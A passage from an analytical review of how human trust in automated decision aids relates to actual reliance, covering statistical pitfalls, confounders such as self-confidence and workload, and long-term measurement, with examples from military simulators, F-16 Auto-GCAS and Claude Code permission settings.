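A study by the military contractor CAE found a much stronger correlation. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 28 people, half of them military pilots and half with little or no flying experience. Participants flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission, they decided whether each of five radar contacts was a real target or a decoy.

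The system combined sensor data from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score for each contact, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the data from each aircraft. After attacking a contact or dismissing it as a decoy, they received a report on whether they had been right.

Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. The recommendations were all good in one mission, all bad in another and mixed in the other two. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a cockpit tablet during each mission, and the rating panel blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds. After each mission, they completed a version of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI.

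Scores on the post-mission scale correlated with compliance (the percentage of recommendations that participants followed) at 0.48 and with accuracy in identifying contacts at 0.41. The in-flight ratings correlated positively with both, but not significantly. In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin describe both trust measures as related to performance, but their correlations support this only for the post-mission scale.

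The correlation of 0.48 comes from about 70 missions, not 70 people. Missions by the same person are not independent, because someone who is generally trusting may give high ratings in all four. If the data had come from 70 different people, the true correlation would plausibly lie between 0.28 and 0.64. With only 28 independent results, the range would be 0.13 to 0.72. Both ranges overlap with the range of plausible correlations from the Army study, so the two studies are statistically compatible.

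Participants also completed the trust scale after learning whether their decisions had been right. Their trust during the mission may have influenced their behaviour, but their behaviour and its results may also have influenced their scores, since a participant who followed a recommendation and then learned that it was correct had a good reason to rate the system highly.

### How pooling can create a correlation

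A more serious problem is that Scielzo and Lin pooled missions in which the system worked well with missions in which it worked badly. The average in-flight trust rating was 3.82 in the two missions they classed as good and 2.37 in the two they classed as bad, and compliance also differed sharply. Trust and compliance could therefore have risen and fallen together because both depended on the quality of the recommendations.

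In an invented example, four operators each fly one mission with a good aid and one with a bad aid. Trust is a score out of 100, and acceptance is a percentage.

| Operator | Good aid: trust | Good aid: acceptance | Bad aid: trust | Bad aid: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

The correlation between trust and acceptance is zero both among the four operators using the good aid and among those using the bad aid. But if an analyst pools all eight missions, the correlation is 0.50, about the same as in the CAE study. A commander who concluded from the pooled figure that the most trusting operators accepted the most recommendations would be wrong.

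This does not prove that pooling produced all of the 0.48 correlation. To show how much remains, Scielzo and Lin would have to calculate the correlation within each mission or adjust for the quality of the recommendations.

The lack of a significant result for the in-flight ratings is puzzling for the same reason. Differences between missions explained about 46% of the variation in these ratings and 58% of the variation in compliance. If both were higher when the system was good, pooling the missions should have produced a correlation of roughly 0.5 (the square root of 0.46 × 0.58), even if the two were unrelated within each mission. Perhaps Scielzo and Lin grouped the data differently for this calculation, or perhaps people who gave higher ratings within a mission complied less. It is too early to conclude that in-flight ratings are worse than post-mission questionnaires.

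Pooling data across conditions can reverse the direction of a correlation. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), the overall correlation between trust in the AI and agreement with its advice was 0.43, but the correlation was negative in each of the three explanation conditions the paper lists (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

### Averages that hide individual decisions

Correlations also look stronger when researchers average many decisions first. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked 60 laypeople to answer science questions and 20 doctors to diagnose patients, with advice from an AI assistant. On each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw the advice, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

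Srinivasan and Thomason then took the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. They grouped these by the person's most recent trust rating and calculated the switch fraction for each group. People gave each rating before making the next decision, so this procedure avoids the CAE study's timing problem. The correlations between trust and the switch fraction ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

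These figures describe averages at each level of trust, which are much easier to predict than single decisions. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time when their trust is 0, rising steadily to 70% when their trust is 10. The correlation between trust and the average switch fraction is then 1. But if every trust level is equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions to switch is only about 0.25. At every level of trust, some people switch and others don't, and averaging removes that variation.

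The groups also contain different mixtures of people because, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, someone who generally distrusts the AI contributes more low-trust decisions than other participants. The correlations therefore do not show whether people switch more often when their own trust rises or whether trusting people switch more often than distrustful ones.

The differences could still matter in practice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. But Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from records of the interactions, and none was accurate enough to identify moments of high or low trust.

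### Differences between people and changes within a person

A test team that wants to identify operators likely to rely too much on an aid, so that it can give them more training, needs the correlation between trust and reliance across operators. To predict whether an operator will rely on the aid less after a failure has lowered her trust, the team needs to compare her trust and reliance at different times. Patton's average correlation of 0.15 is across operators, so it applies only to the first case.

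Evaluators can estimate both relations if they measure each operator's trust and reliance several times. They calculate her average trust over all missions, and then how far her trust in each mission was above or below that average. A simple model is:

Reliance in a mission = *a* + *b* × operator's average trust + *w* × (trust in this mission − operator's average trust) + *q* × aid's reliability in this mission

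Here, *b* shows whether operators who are generally more trusting rely on the aid more, *w* shows whether an operator relies on it more when her trust is higher than usual, and *q* accounts for the effect of the aid's reliability. The model should also give each operator her own baseline level of reliance, so that it doesn't treat four missions by one person as if they came from four people.

In the example with four operators, *b* is zero because the operators with higher average trust do not accept more recommendations. But every operator's trust and acceptance both fall by 20 points when the aid is bad, so *w*, the relation within each person, is 1 if the analyst leaves the aid's reliability out of the model. If she includes it, she cannot estimate *w*, because the operators' trust changed only when the aid changed. She cannot tell whether they accepted fewer recommendations because they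 trusted the aid less or because they could see that its recommendations were wrong.

To separate these explanations, a test team has to vary operators' trust while keeping the aid's performance the same. For instance, halfway through a trial, the team could give some operators an accurate briefing on the aid's past failures and give the others a briefing on an unrelated subject. If the first group's trust and acceptance both fell relative to the second group's, the team would have better evidence that trust affects reliance. The evidence would still not be conclusive, because the briefing might also teach operators which outputs to check.

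The Army study measured aviators repeatedly, so its data could be used to analyse both differences between aviators and changes within each aviator. However, Ranes and colleagues report only one result for each behaviour's link with state trust, so readers can't tell whether these differences and changes had separate effects.

### Can unreliable measurement explain the weak link?

Evaluators can estimate how strong a correlation would be without measurement noise by reversing the formula given earlier:

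Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the reliance measure)

Trust questionnaires usually have high internal consistency. For example, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports values of 0.94 and 0.95 for the two parts of a trust scale, so 0.9 is a reasonable assumption for their reliability. Measures of reliance can be much noisier. If their reliability is 0.5, Patton's average correlation, corrected for measurement error, becomes 0.15 / √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.22. Trust would then account for about 5% of the variation in reliance instead of 2%.

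A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a short log. Suppose operators accept 80% of recommendations on average, and their true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of nine percentage points. An operator's observed rate will also vary by chance, more so when she has received fewer recommendations.

| Recommendations per operator | Standard deviation due to chance | Reliability of the acceptance rate | Corrected value of 0.15 |
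|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 9 points | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.84 | 0.17 |

With only five contacts per mission, the compliance rates in the CAE study were probably quite noisy. A test team can check its own data by calculating each operator's acceptance rate separately for odd- and even-numbered recommendations. If the correlation between the two halves is *h*, the reliability of the full log is 2*h* / (1 + *h*). A correlation of 0.33, for example, gives a reliability of 0.5. The two halves should contain equally difficult cases, and operators should have worked with the same aid under similar conditions.

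Noise alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.15 only if the reliance measure had a reliability of 0.10. In the example above, reliability would be that low if researchers judged each operator on about two recommendations. Most experiments probably measure reliance better than that, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as workload and operators' confidence in their own judgment.

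## Why do trust and reliance come apart?

An operator deciding whether to follow an aid considers how good she thinks it is, but she may also consider how well she could do the task herself, how much time she has, what her orders are and who will take the blame for a mistake. Any of these other factors can change her reliance while her trust stays the same. Parasuraman and Riley warned that automation use is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact and because people differ greatly.

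### Confidence in doing the task by hand

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people compare automation with themselves. In their experiments, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. By their account, operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own manual skill:

Tendency to use the automation = trust − self-confidence

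Suppose an operator rates her trust in an aid that labels vehicles, and her confidence in labeling them herself, from 1 to 10. By day, she gives the aid a 7 and herself a 9. Her trust is 2 points below her self-confidence, so she labels vehicles by hand. At night the aid makes more mistakes and her trust falls to 6, but she can barely make out the vehicles and her self-confidence falls to 3. Her trust is now 3 points above her self-confidence, so she uses the aid. She relies on the aid more even though she trusts it less, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a trust questionnaire alone.

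In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust alone predicted use of the automation poorly. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use for the experiment's 18 participants, all between −0.17 and −0.23. The sample was too small to show that the true relation is negative, but the correlations are no evidence that people who trusted the automation more used it more.

Self-confidence can also influence trust. Kantowitz and colleagues (1997) found that a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well. In the image-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, an aid's failure lowered trust slightly more when participants had succeeded on their own, though the difference was marginal. Operators may therefore lose trust faster in an aid that fails at something they find easy.

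### Patton's three experiments

Patton tested Lee and Moray's account with aids that people could switch on or off. In the first experiment, 150 undergraduates managed a simulated warehouse, dispatching trucks as they filled up while matching package codes. An optional aid told them when a truck was full, and was right in 13 of 15 cases. After trying the task with and without the aid, students chose whether to use it, once with easy package codes and once with hard ones.

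The other two experiments used a naval task. Participants steered their own ship and watched how other ships moved in response. One ship was hostile, and participants had to work out which one and whether it was hunting or shadowing them. An optional aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow or red. In the second experiment, 50 people searched among 5 to 20 ships. In the third, 86 people searched among 2, 15 or 28.

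| Experiment | Trust and use | Self-confidence and use | Trust minus self-confidence, and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Lower trust only among students who never chose the aid | Lower self-confidence at each step up in use | Larger difference at each step up in use |
| 5 to 20 ships | 0.25, not significant | Not reported | 0.27, not significant |
| 2, 15 or 28 ships | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.32 |

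The warehouse and third experiments support Lee and Moray's account, while the second is inconclusive. In the third, the difference between trust and self-confidence explained about 10% of the variation in use, compared with 8% for self-confidence alone and 1% for trust alone, so most of the predictive power came from self-confidence. When Patton also took the number of ships into account, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not.

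The third experiment also produced a pattern much like the day and night example. People used the aid in 45% of trials with two ships and 83% of trials with 28 ships. Average trust was only slightly higher with 28 ships (3.49 versus 3.20), but self-confidence was much lower (2.17 versus 3.31). These averages come from different groups of people, so they do not show how any one person changed.

In all three experiments, participants rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing whether to use the aid. Some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the choice they had just made. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking for the ratings before the choice.

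Researchers should report operators' trust in the aid and their self-confidence separately, because the difference between the two scores contains the measurement noise of both and hides their levels. An operator who rates both the aid and herself at 9 has a difference of zero, as does one who rates both at 2, but the second trusts neither the aid nor herself. A 1999 driving study by Lee, Gore and Campbell found that this combination of low trust and low self-confidence increased drivers' workload.

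Self-confidence may also be a poor guide to skill. In the warehouse, students matched 93% of the easy codes and 81% of the hard ones. They also dispatched trucks less well when the codes were hard, but their self-confidence in dispatching hardly changed. In the second experiment, people who did badly by hand were no more likely than others to switch on the aid, although it raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%.

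One experiment in Patton's review contradicts Lee and Moray's account. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University inspected products with an aid that was always on. For half of them, the aid was worse at the task than they were. Students' confidence in their own decisions averaged 3.5 out of 5, while trust in the poor aid averaged 2.5, so they should have ignored it. They partly followed it anyway and did worse than they had alone. Across both groups, students with more trust relied more on the aid's all-clear signals (a correlation of 0.31), whereas self-confidence did not predict reliance.

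Patton suggests that choosing to switch on an aid may differ from deciding whether to follow one that is always on. If so, operators' self-confidence may matter more for an optional autopilot than for a targeting display that labels every vehicle automatically.

### Too much work to do without the aid

Suppose an operator classifies 95% of vehicles correctly on a quiet watch, when she has 20 seconds for each, but only 60% on a busy one, when she has four. An aid that is right 80% of the time is less accurate than she is on the quiet watch but more accurate on the busy one. Even if her trust in the aid stays equally low all day, it makes sense for her to rely on it when she is busy.

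Several experiments fit this explanation. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) found that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. Patton cites three other studies with the same pattern, but also two with the opposite pattern. In the Army study described earlier, aviators who reported a higher workload were more likely to comply with prompts to switch on automation.

Workload may also lower trust. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust?*) asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map of past bombings and insurgent activity favoured one route, while an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less.

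If workload raises reliance and lowers trust, an increase in workload will move the two in opposite directions. But the evidence for these effects comes from separate studies, and Pearson and colleagues analysed the students' trust ratings, not their choice of route. Their workload questionnaire also had low internal consistency (an alpha of 0.49). Because they did not vary the workload, distrust of the map may have made the decision harder for students, rather than a harder decision lowering their trust.

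Experiments that measured trust and reliance at different workloads have conflicting results. Chien and colleagues found that trust and alert compliance were higher when people had more to do, but non-alert reliance was highest when they had less to do. Zhang and Yang found no change in trust or reliance. Patton calls the overall results inconclusive.

The results may differ partly because a different task became harder in each case. In the warehouse, the aid helped only with the trucks, and making the package codes harder did not significantly change how often students chose it. In the naval task, adding ships made the aided task itself harder, and use of the aid rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships.

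### Orders, procedures and the cost of saying no

Hoff and Bashir identified conditions that affect how strongly trust and reliance are related, including how free operators are to decide whether to use the automation (decisional freedom) and whether they can judge how much it is helping them.

Suppose one operator would accept 50% of an aid's recommendations on her own, and a more trusting colleague would accept 90%. Their unit then orders them to accept all recommendations about routine traffic, which are 80% of the total, and lets them decide on the rest. The first operator's acceptance rate becomes 80% + (20% × 0.5) = 90%, and her colleague's becomes 80% + (20% × 0.9) = 98%. The order has reduced the difference between them from 40 percentage points to eight without changing how much either operator trusts the aid.

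Standard procedures and interfaces can have the same effect. If accepting a label takes one key press but rejecting it means choosing a reason from a menu and notifying a supervisor, an operator may accept labels she mildly doubts. Evaluators can test for this by making both responses take the same number of steps for half of the operators.

An operator may also receive instructions that conflict with the aid. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided in mid-air. One crew had received an automated warning to climb and the other a warning to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Pearson and colleagues present the accident partly as a decision to trust a human over automation. Obeying the controller does not by itself show that, because pilots who trusted their warning system could still have felt bound to obey him.

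### The cost of checking

An operator who knows that an aid makes mistakes may still accept its labels unchecked because checking takes too much effort. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time and she loses 10 points for accepting a wrong label. She then loses one point on average for each label she accepts without checking. If a check would reveal any mistake and takes effort worth half a point, she should check. If the imagery loads slowly and the check takes effort worth two points, she should accept the label unchecked. She should rely on the aid only in the second case, although she estimates its accuracy at 90% in both.

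The 2012 Berlin experiment varied how much checking each fault required. Students made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. An evaluator could better isolate the effect of effort by keeping the cases the same and changing only the number of clicks needed to open the evidence.

### Who takes the blame

Accountability can push reliance in either direction, depending on which mistakes bring more blame. Suppose an operator disagrees with an aid about whether a vehicle is hostile and gives the aid a 40% chance of being right. If blame were equal, she would keep her own answer. But suppose her superiors blame her three times as heavily for wrongly overriding the aid as for wrongly accepting its advice:

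- Expected blame for overriding: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- Expected blame for accepting: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

An operator can protect herself from blame by accepting an answer she thinks is probably wrong. But if wrong acceptances brought three times as much blame as wrong overrides, her expected blame would be 0.4 for overriding and 1.8 for accepting, so she would override.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer of the mistakes that come from relying too heavily on automation. The result may not apply to a unit that holds operators accountable mainly for departing from an automated aid's advice.

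Higher stakes can also make people want to share responsibility. Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that people took more advice from others when a task was more important. Even experts accepted about 20% of the advice they received from novices, perhaps because they didn't want to reject it completely. Those advisers were human, and people may not feel the same obligation towards software. But Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people relied more on automation when the risk was higher, while in the convoy study perceived risk did not affect trust in automation. These results are consistent with risk changing reliance without changing trust, though Pearson and colleagues point out that Lyons and Stokes had only 40 participants and may have presented the human adviser inconsistently.

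### When the aid is the only help at hand

People also rely on a source because it is available. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems and described how they sought help with their studies.

The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, which they criticised for inventing facts and being bad at mathematics. But they said they often avoided asking people because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. AI was private and always available. One student who knew about its mistakes admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Another said AI was the only option at two in the morning.

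A military analyst might have similar reasons to consult a chatbot instead of waking a specialist or admitting ignorance to a commander. But Pal and colleagues recorded only what students said about their use, and eight volunteers are too few to estimate how common the pattern is. People may also misjudge their own reasons, or sound more sceptical of AI in an interview than they are when using it. To find out whether availability causes reliance, researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving some analysts a specialist on call and comparing their logs with those of analysts without one.

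Which adviser people trust more may not be enough to predict which one they follow. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to which adviser they followed.

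### Evidence that trust still matters

None of these causes makes trust irrelevant. Some researchers have used mediation analysis to estimate how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Here, a more reliable aid might raise trust, and higher trust might then raise reliance:

Effect carried by trust = effect of reliability on trust × effect of trust on reliance when the aid's reliability is the same

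Suppose that raising an aid's reliability from 60% to 90% raises operators' agreement with it by 20 percentage points and their trust in it by 2 points out of 10. Suppose also that, among operators using the same aid, each extra point of trust is associated with 3 percentage points more agreement. The increase in trust then accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 20 points. The other 14 have other causes, such as operators seeing for themselves that particular alerts are correct.

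*The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015) applied this method to 44 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system that was either 90% or 60% reliable. Trust accounted for part of the effect of reliability on how often they agreed with the system, but not for the effect on their reaction times. This is another reason not to treat reaction time as a measure of trust.

The researchers measured trust halfway through the session, so that it came before some of the behaviour they wanted to explain. However, they varied the system's reliability rather than people's trust, so another difference between people, such as self-confidence, could have influenced both trust and agreement.

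In the same experiment, trust did not explain why false alarms and misses had different effects. A single trust score may be too crude to capture the difference, because people may trust a system's alerts and its silence to different degrees. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, examined this possibility and found that false alarms did affect compliance with alerts through trust. They propose that trust can have this effect only when the operator clearly has a choice and depending on the system involves some risk. This agrees with Hoff and Bashir's point about decisional freedom, and suggests that exercises with strict orders or no consequences are unlikely to show a link between trust and reliance.

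Trust may matter most before an operator has used a system. In Patton's warehouse study, students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but among those who used it, higher trust did not predict how often they did so. Patton notes that everyone in her experiments had to try the aid before choosing whether to use it. A soldier who doesn't have to try a new aid might distrust it so much that she never switches it on, and an evaluator who analyses only the logs of active users would miss her.

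### What evaluators need to record

Evaluators cannot tell these causes apart using only a trust score and an acceptance rate. They also need to record other variables that may affect reliance (covariates).

| Possible cause | What to record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Operators' confidence in doing the task unaided, and their unaided accuracy | At the same level of trust, less confident operators rely on the aid more |
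| Workload | Queue length, other tasks under way, and a brief workload rating | Acceptance rises with the queue while trust does not |
| Lack of freedom | Orders and procedures in force, default settings, and the steps needed to accept or reject | Operators with different levels of trust behave alike wherever a rule applies |
| Cost of checking | Time and clicks needed to reach the evidence | Operators check more when the evidence is easier to open |
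| Accountability | Which mistakes operators have to explain, and to whom | Reliance changes when the reporting rules change |
| Availability | Whether another sensor, crewmate or specialist was within reach | Operators use the aid more when the alternatives are missing |

Several of these covariates may change together. On a night watch, the queue may be long, the images dark, the operator unsure of herself and the specialist asleep. If acceptance rises, evaluators cannot tell from the records alone which of these was responsible. To find out, they can replay the same recorded night in a simulator, once with a shorter queue and once with a specialist on call, and randomly assign different operators to each version.

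## Do the measures stay valid over months of use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure reliance and trust calibration immediately after people use a system. According to reviews cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the field has no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

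An armed force that fields an aid will want to know whether operators rely on it more in the sixth month than in the first. Evaluators can compare scores from the two months only if a given score means the same thing in both.

### Changes in the log when reliance is constant

Practice shortens response latency, as it did in the 2012 Berlin experiment. If an operator needs 12 seconds for her usual checks in the first month and 7 seconds in the sixth, her latency has fallen by 42% even though she checks as thoroughly as before. A test team can allow for this by giving operators a few cases without the aid each month and seeing whether their unaided times fall by a similar proportion.

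If a software update raises the aid's accuracy from 90% to 95% and acceptance also rises by five percentage points, operators may be judging labels as strictly as before but finding fewer wrong ones.

An update can also change what a logged approval means, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, it used to ask the user to approve every file change and command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an optional mode in which software makes these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use this mode from 14 August. A command that often needed a user's click in July could therefore run in September with only the software's approval. An analyst who counted every completed command as one the user had accepted would record a jump in reliance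 in mid-August. Users who had chosen their own settings kept them, so the analyst would also need to know the mode of each session.

Smaller changes are also hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts around the time auto mode appeared, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, but the set of prompts had probably changed too. By June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The two approval rates exclude actions that ran without a prompt.

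Evaluators can guard against this by recording the software version and settings with every event. After each update, they can also ask some operators to work through the same recorded cases with the old version and the new one, in random order.

The mix of cases can shift as well. In this invented example, an operator labels both clear and unclear images:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
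| Share of images that are clear | 80% | 40% |
| Acceptance on clear images | 95% | 97% |
| Acceptance on unclear images | 70% | 75% |
| Overall acceptance | 90% | 84% |

She accepts more labels of both kinds than she used to, yet her overall rate has fallen because unclear images have become more common. Evaluators can correct for this by applying the first month's mix to the sixth month's rates:

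Standardised acceptance = (0.8 × 97%) + (0.2 × 75%) = 93%

The corrected figures rise from 90% to 93%. A similar correction would help if an aid began to repeat alerts about the same objects, because clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as repetition increased.

The mix of tasks that users give an AI can change substantially within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Correcting for this shift could remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure, because users choose which work to give the agent. Someone who starts using it for reports as well as code relies on it for more of their work, even if they accept its output at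 the same rate. The correction is safer when operators don't choose their cases, as with radar tracks that arrive during a watch.

Crew rotation can also change the average acceptance rate without any operator behaving differently. Suppose five operators accept 95% of recommendations and five accept 75%, for an average of 85%. If the five more sceptical operators leave and their replacements all accept 95%, the average rises to 95%. Civilian records have the same problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. One suggested reason is that the number of users doubled by mid-February, which brought in different people and work. A test team can report results for operators who were present throughout separately from results for those who joined or left.

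### Changes in questionnaire scores

Tired respondents can make trust look more stable than it is. An operator who copies last month's answers to finish quickly gets the same score even if her trust has changed, and copied answers are harder to notice than a missing form.

The average trust score can rise or fall because some operators stop answering the questionnaire. Suppose 20 operators rate their trust at 5 and another 20 rate it at 3, so the average is 4.0. Six months later, nobody's trust has changed, but 10 of the operators who gave a 3 no longer respond, so the average is 4.3. Evaluators can detect this by recalculating the first survey's average using only the operators who also answered the last one. Here that average is also 4.3, so the rise came from the change in who answered.

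Operators may also come to use the scale differently. An operator may rate her first AI aid a 5 because it is better than she feared. Six months later, after seeing a better aid in another unit, she rates hers a 4, although she is as willing to depend on it as before. Psychologists call this a response shift.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) provides civilian evidence that attitudes towards AI and dependence on it can change in different directions over time. The study followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. Because the dependence ratings rose, a general shift towards lower ratings does not explain the weaker attitudes. AI may have become too ordinary to provoke strong feelings, or people may have changed their idea of what counts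 as a strong feeling. The dependence ratings are also self-reports, so they do not show how much the participants' behaviour changed.

### Tests of measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of trust give the same ratings, on average, in different groups or at different times. Researchers test this with a model in which each item's rating depends on the respondent's underlying trust:

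Expected rating = starting point + slope × trust

The slope is how much the rating rises with each extra point of trust. Analysts then check three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

1. The same items still form the same groups, such as separate trust and distrust factors (configural invariance).
2. Each item has the same slope as before (metric invariance).
3. Each item also has the same starting point as before (scalar invariance).

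To test the second and third conditions, researchers set the slopes or starting points equal at both times and check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. They need the second condition to compare across months how strongly trust relates to something else, and the third to compare average scores.

Suppose a unit's network starts to fail every week. Operators trust the aid's labels as much as before, but they now rate the item "The system is dependable" at 4.3 instead of 5.0 because they cannot always connect to the system. That item's starting point has dropped by 0.7, while those of the other items have not changed. An analyst who finds this can leave the item out of the comparison or allow its starting point to differ over time.

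The test is hard to use in a single unit, because the models usually need a few hundred respondents. It does not work for a one-item trust probe, which has no other items for comparison. It can also fail to detect a response shift that affects every item. If operators become stricter in rating all 12 statements in the Jian checklist, the ratings may fall together as they would if trust had fallen.

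To help with that problem, each survey can include the same description of an imaginary aid for operators to rate, such as one that labels nine in 10 vehicles correctly by day and six in 10 at night. If their average rating for this aid falls from 5.2 to 4.5 while the rating for their own aid falls from 5.0 to 4.3, they have probably become stricter raters. If only the rating for their own aid falls, their trust in it has probably declined.

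### F-16 pilots and a system that rarely acts

The US Air Force has followed pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) during operational flying. Auto-GCAS takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a plan for a four-year field study, with visits to air bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and a large survey that opened in April 2015.

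*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. The researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it and whether it affected their flying. They derived the factors that influence trust from the interviews instead of starting with a fixed list.

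Pilots generally accepted the system, and Ho and colleagues judged their trust appropriate. That trust depended partly on the system's record of saving lives. Pilots also kept a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware problems, which may have protected their opinion of the system as a whole. The researchers were surprised that pilots said activations had not damaged the system's reputation. They also did not expect that a display cue, which lets pilots anticipate an activation, could change how they fly.

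A flight log would contain none of these reasons, but the interviews and surveys provide little evidence about reliance because the system so rarely acts. In an online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12%, or roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. The rest were judging the system without having seen it take control of their own aircraft.

Even a complete log of activations would be empty for most pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s since late 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11. These counts include only saved aircraft, and there may have been many other activations. But a dozen saves across a fleet over several years are far too few to track any pilot's behaviour from one year to the next.

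A lack of activations is no more informative. A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS completely and one who would like to remove it produce the same record if neither flies dangerously close to the ground. Pilots who rely on the system might instead fly lower or pull up later because they expect it to prevent a crash. Evaluators could look for this by comparing the height at which pilots begin their own recovery before and after their aircraft receives the system. They could also compare the same manoeuvres in a simulator with the system on and off.

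News about a rarely triggered system can change operators' trust in it even when they have no new experience with it. In February 2015, two months before the survey opened, press reports credited Auto-GCAS with saving its first F-16, over Syria. A pilot who read the story might have trusted the system more in April than in January. That would be a real change in trust, but he might have flown as before.

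### Two hundred hours of optionally piloted flight

Flight tests in Canada produced far more behaviour to examine. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat light aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. On crewed flights, a safety pilot could switch the software off and take over.

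Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own test flights, which had not been designed to study trust. They estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust they would have needed to leave it in control. In this model, the pilot takes over when the required level of trust rises above the actual level, so a takeover can happen even when trust has not changed.

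For example, the pilots saw little risk in letting the software taxi, but sometimes did it themselves because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. They tended to do so when the flight was not meant to test taxiing. Wang and colleagues attributed this to impatience, but an evaluator who counted takeovers would probably have recorded it as distrust. The number of takeovers could also have risen over the months simply because fewer flights were meant to test taxiing.

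During take-off, pilots left the software in control but kept a hand over the switch that would disengage it. A log of control inputs would show full reliance, and only the cockpit video shows how ready they were to take over. In cruise, the software held course more precisely than the pilots could, and their trust slowly grew. But when a test required the aircraft to rock repeatedly to measure its stability, pilots tolerated larger and faster movements if they were flying it themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

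The study is useful for its descriptions of behaviour, but not as a test of whether trust predicts reliance. The participants based their trust estimates partly on when they had disengaged the software and on their own wary body language, so the estimates were bound to match the behaviour. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. The tests lasted three years, but each published trust curve covers only a short sequence, such as one landing. A curve for the whole period would have been hard to interpret because some of the flights were for adjusting the software.

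### Too few errors to judge an operator

When an aid is accurate, evaluators have few chances to see whether an operator catches its mistakes. For example, if an aid gives each operator 200 recommendations a month and gets 1% of them wrong, each operator will see about 12 errors in six months (200 × 0.01 × 6).

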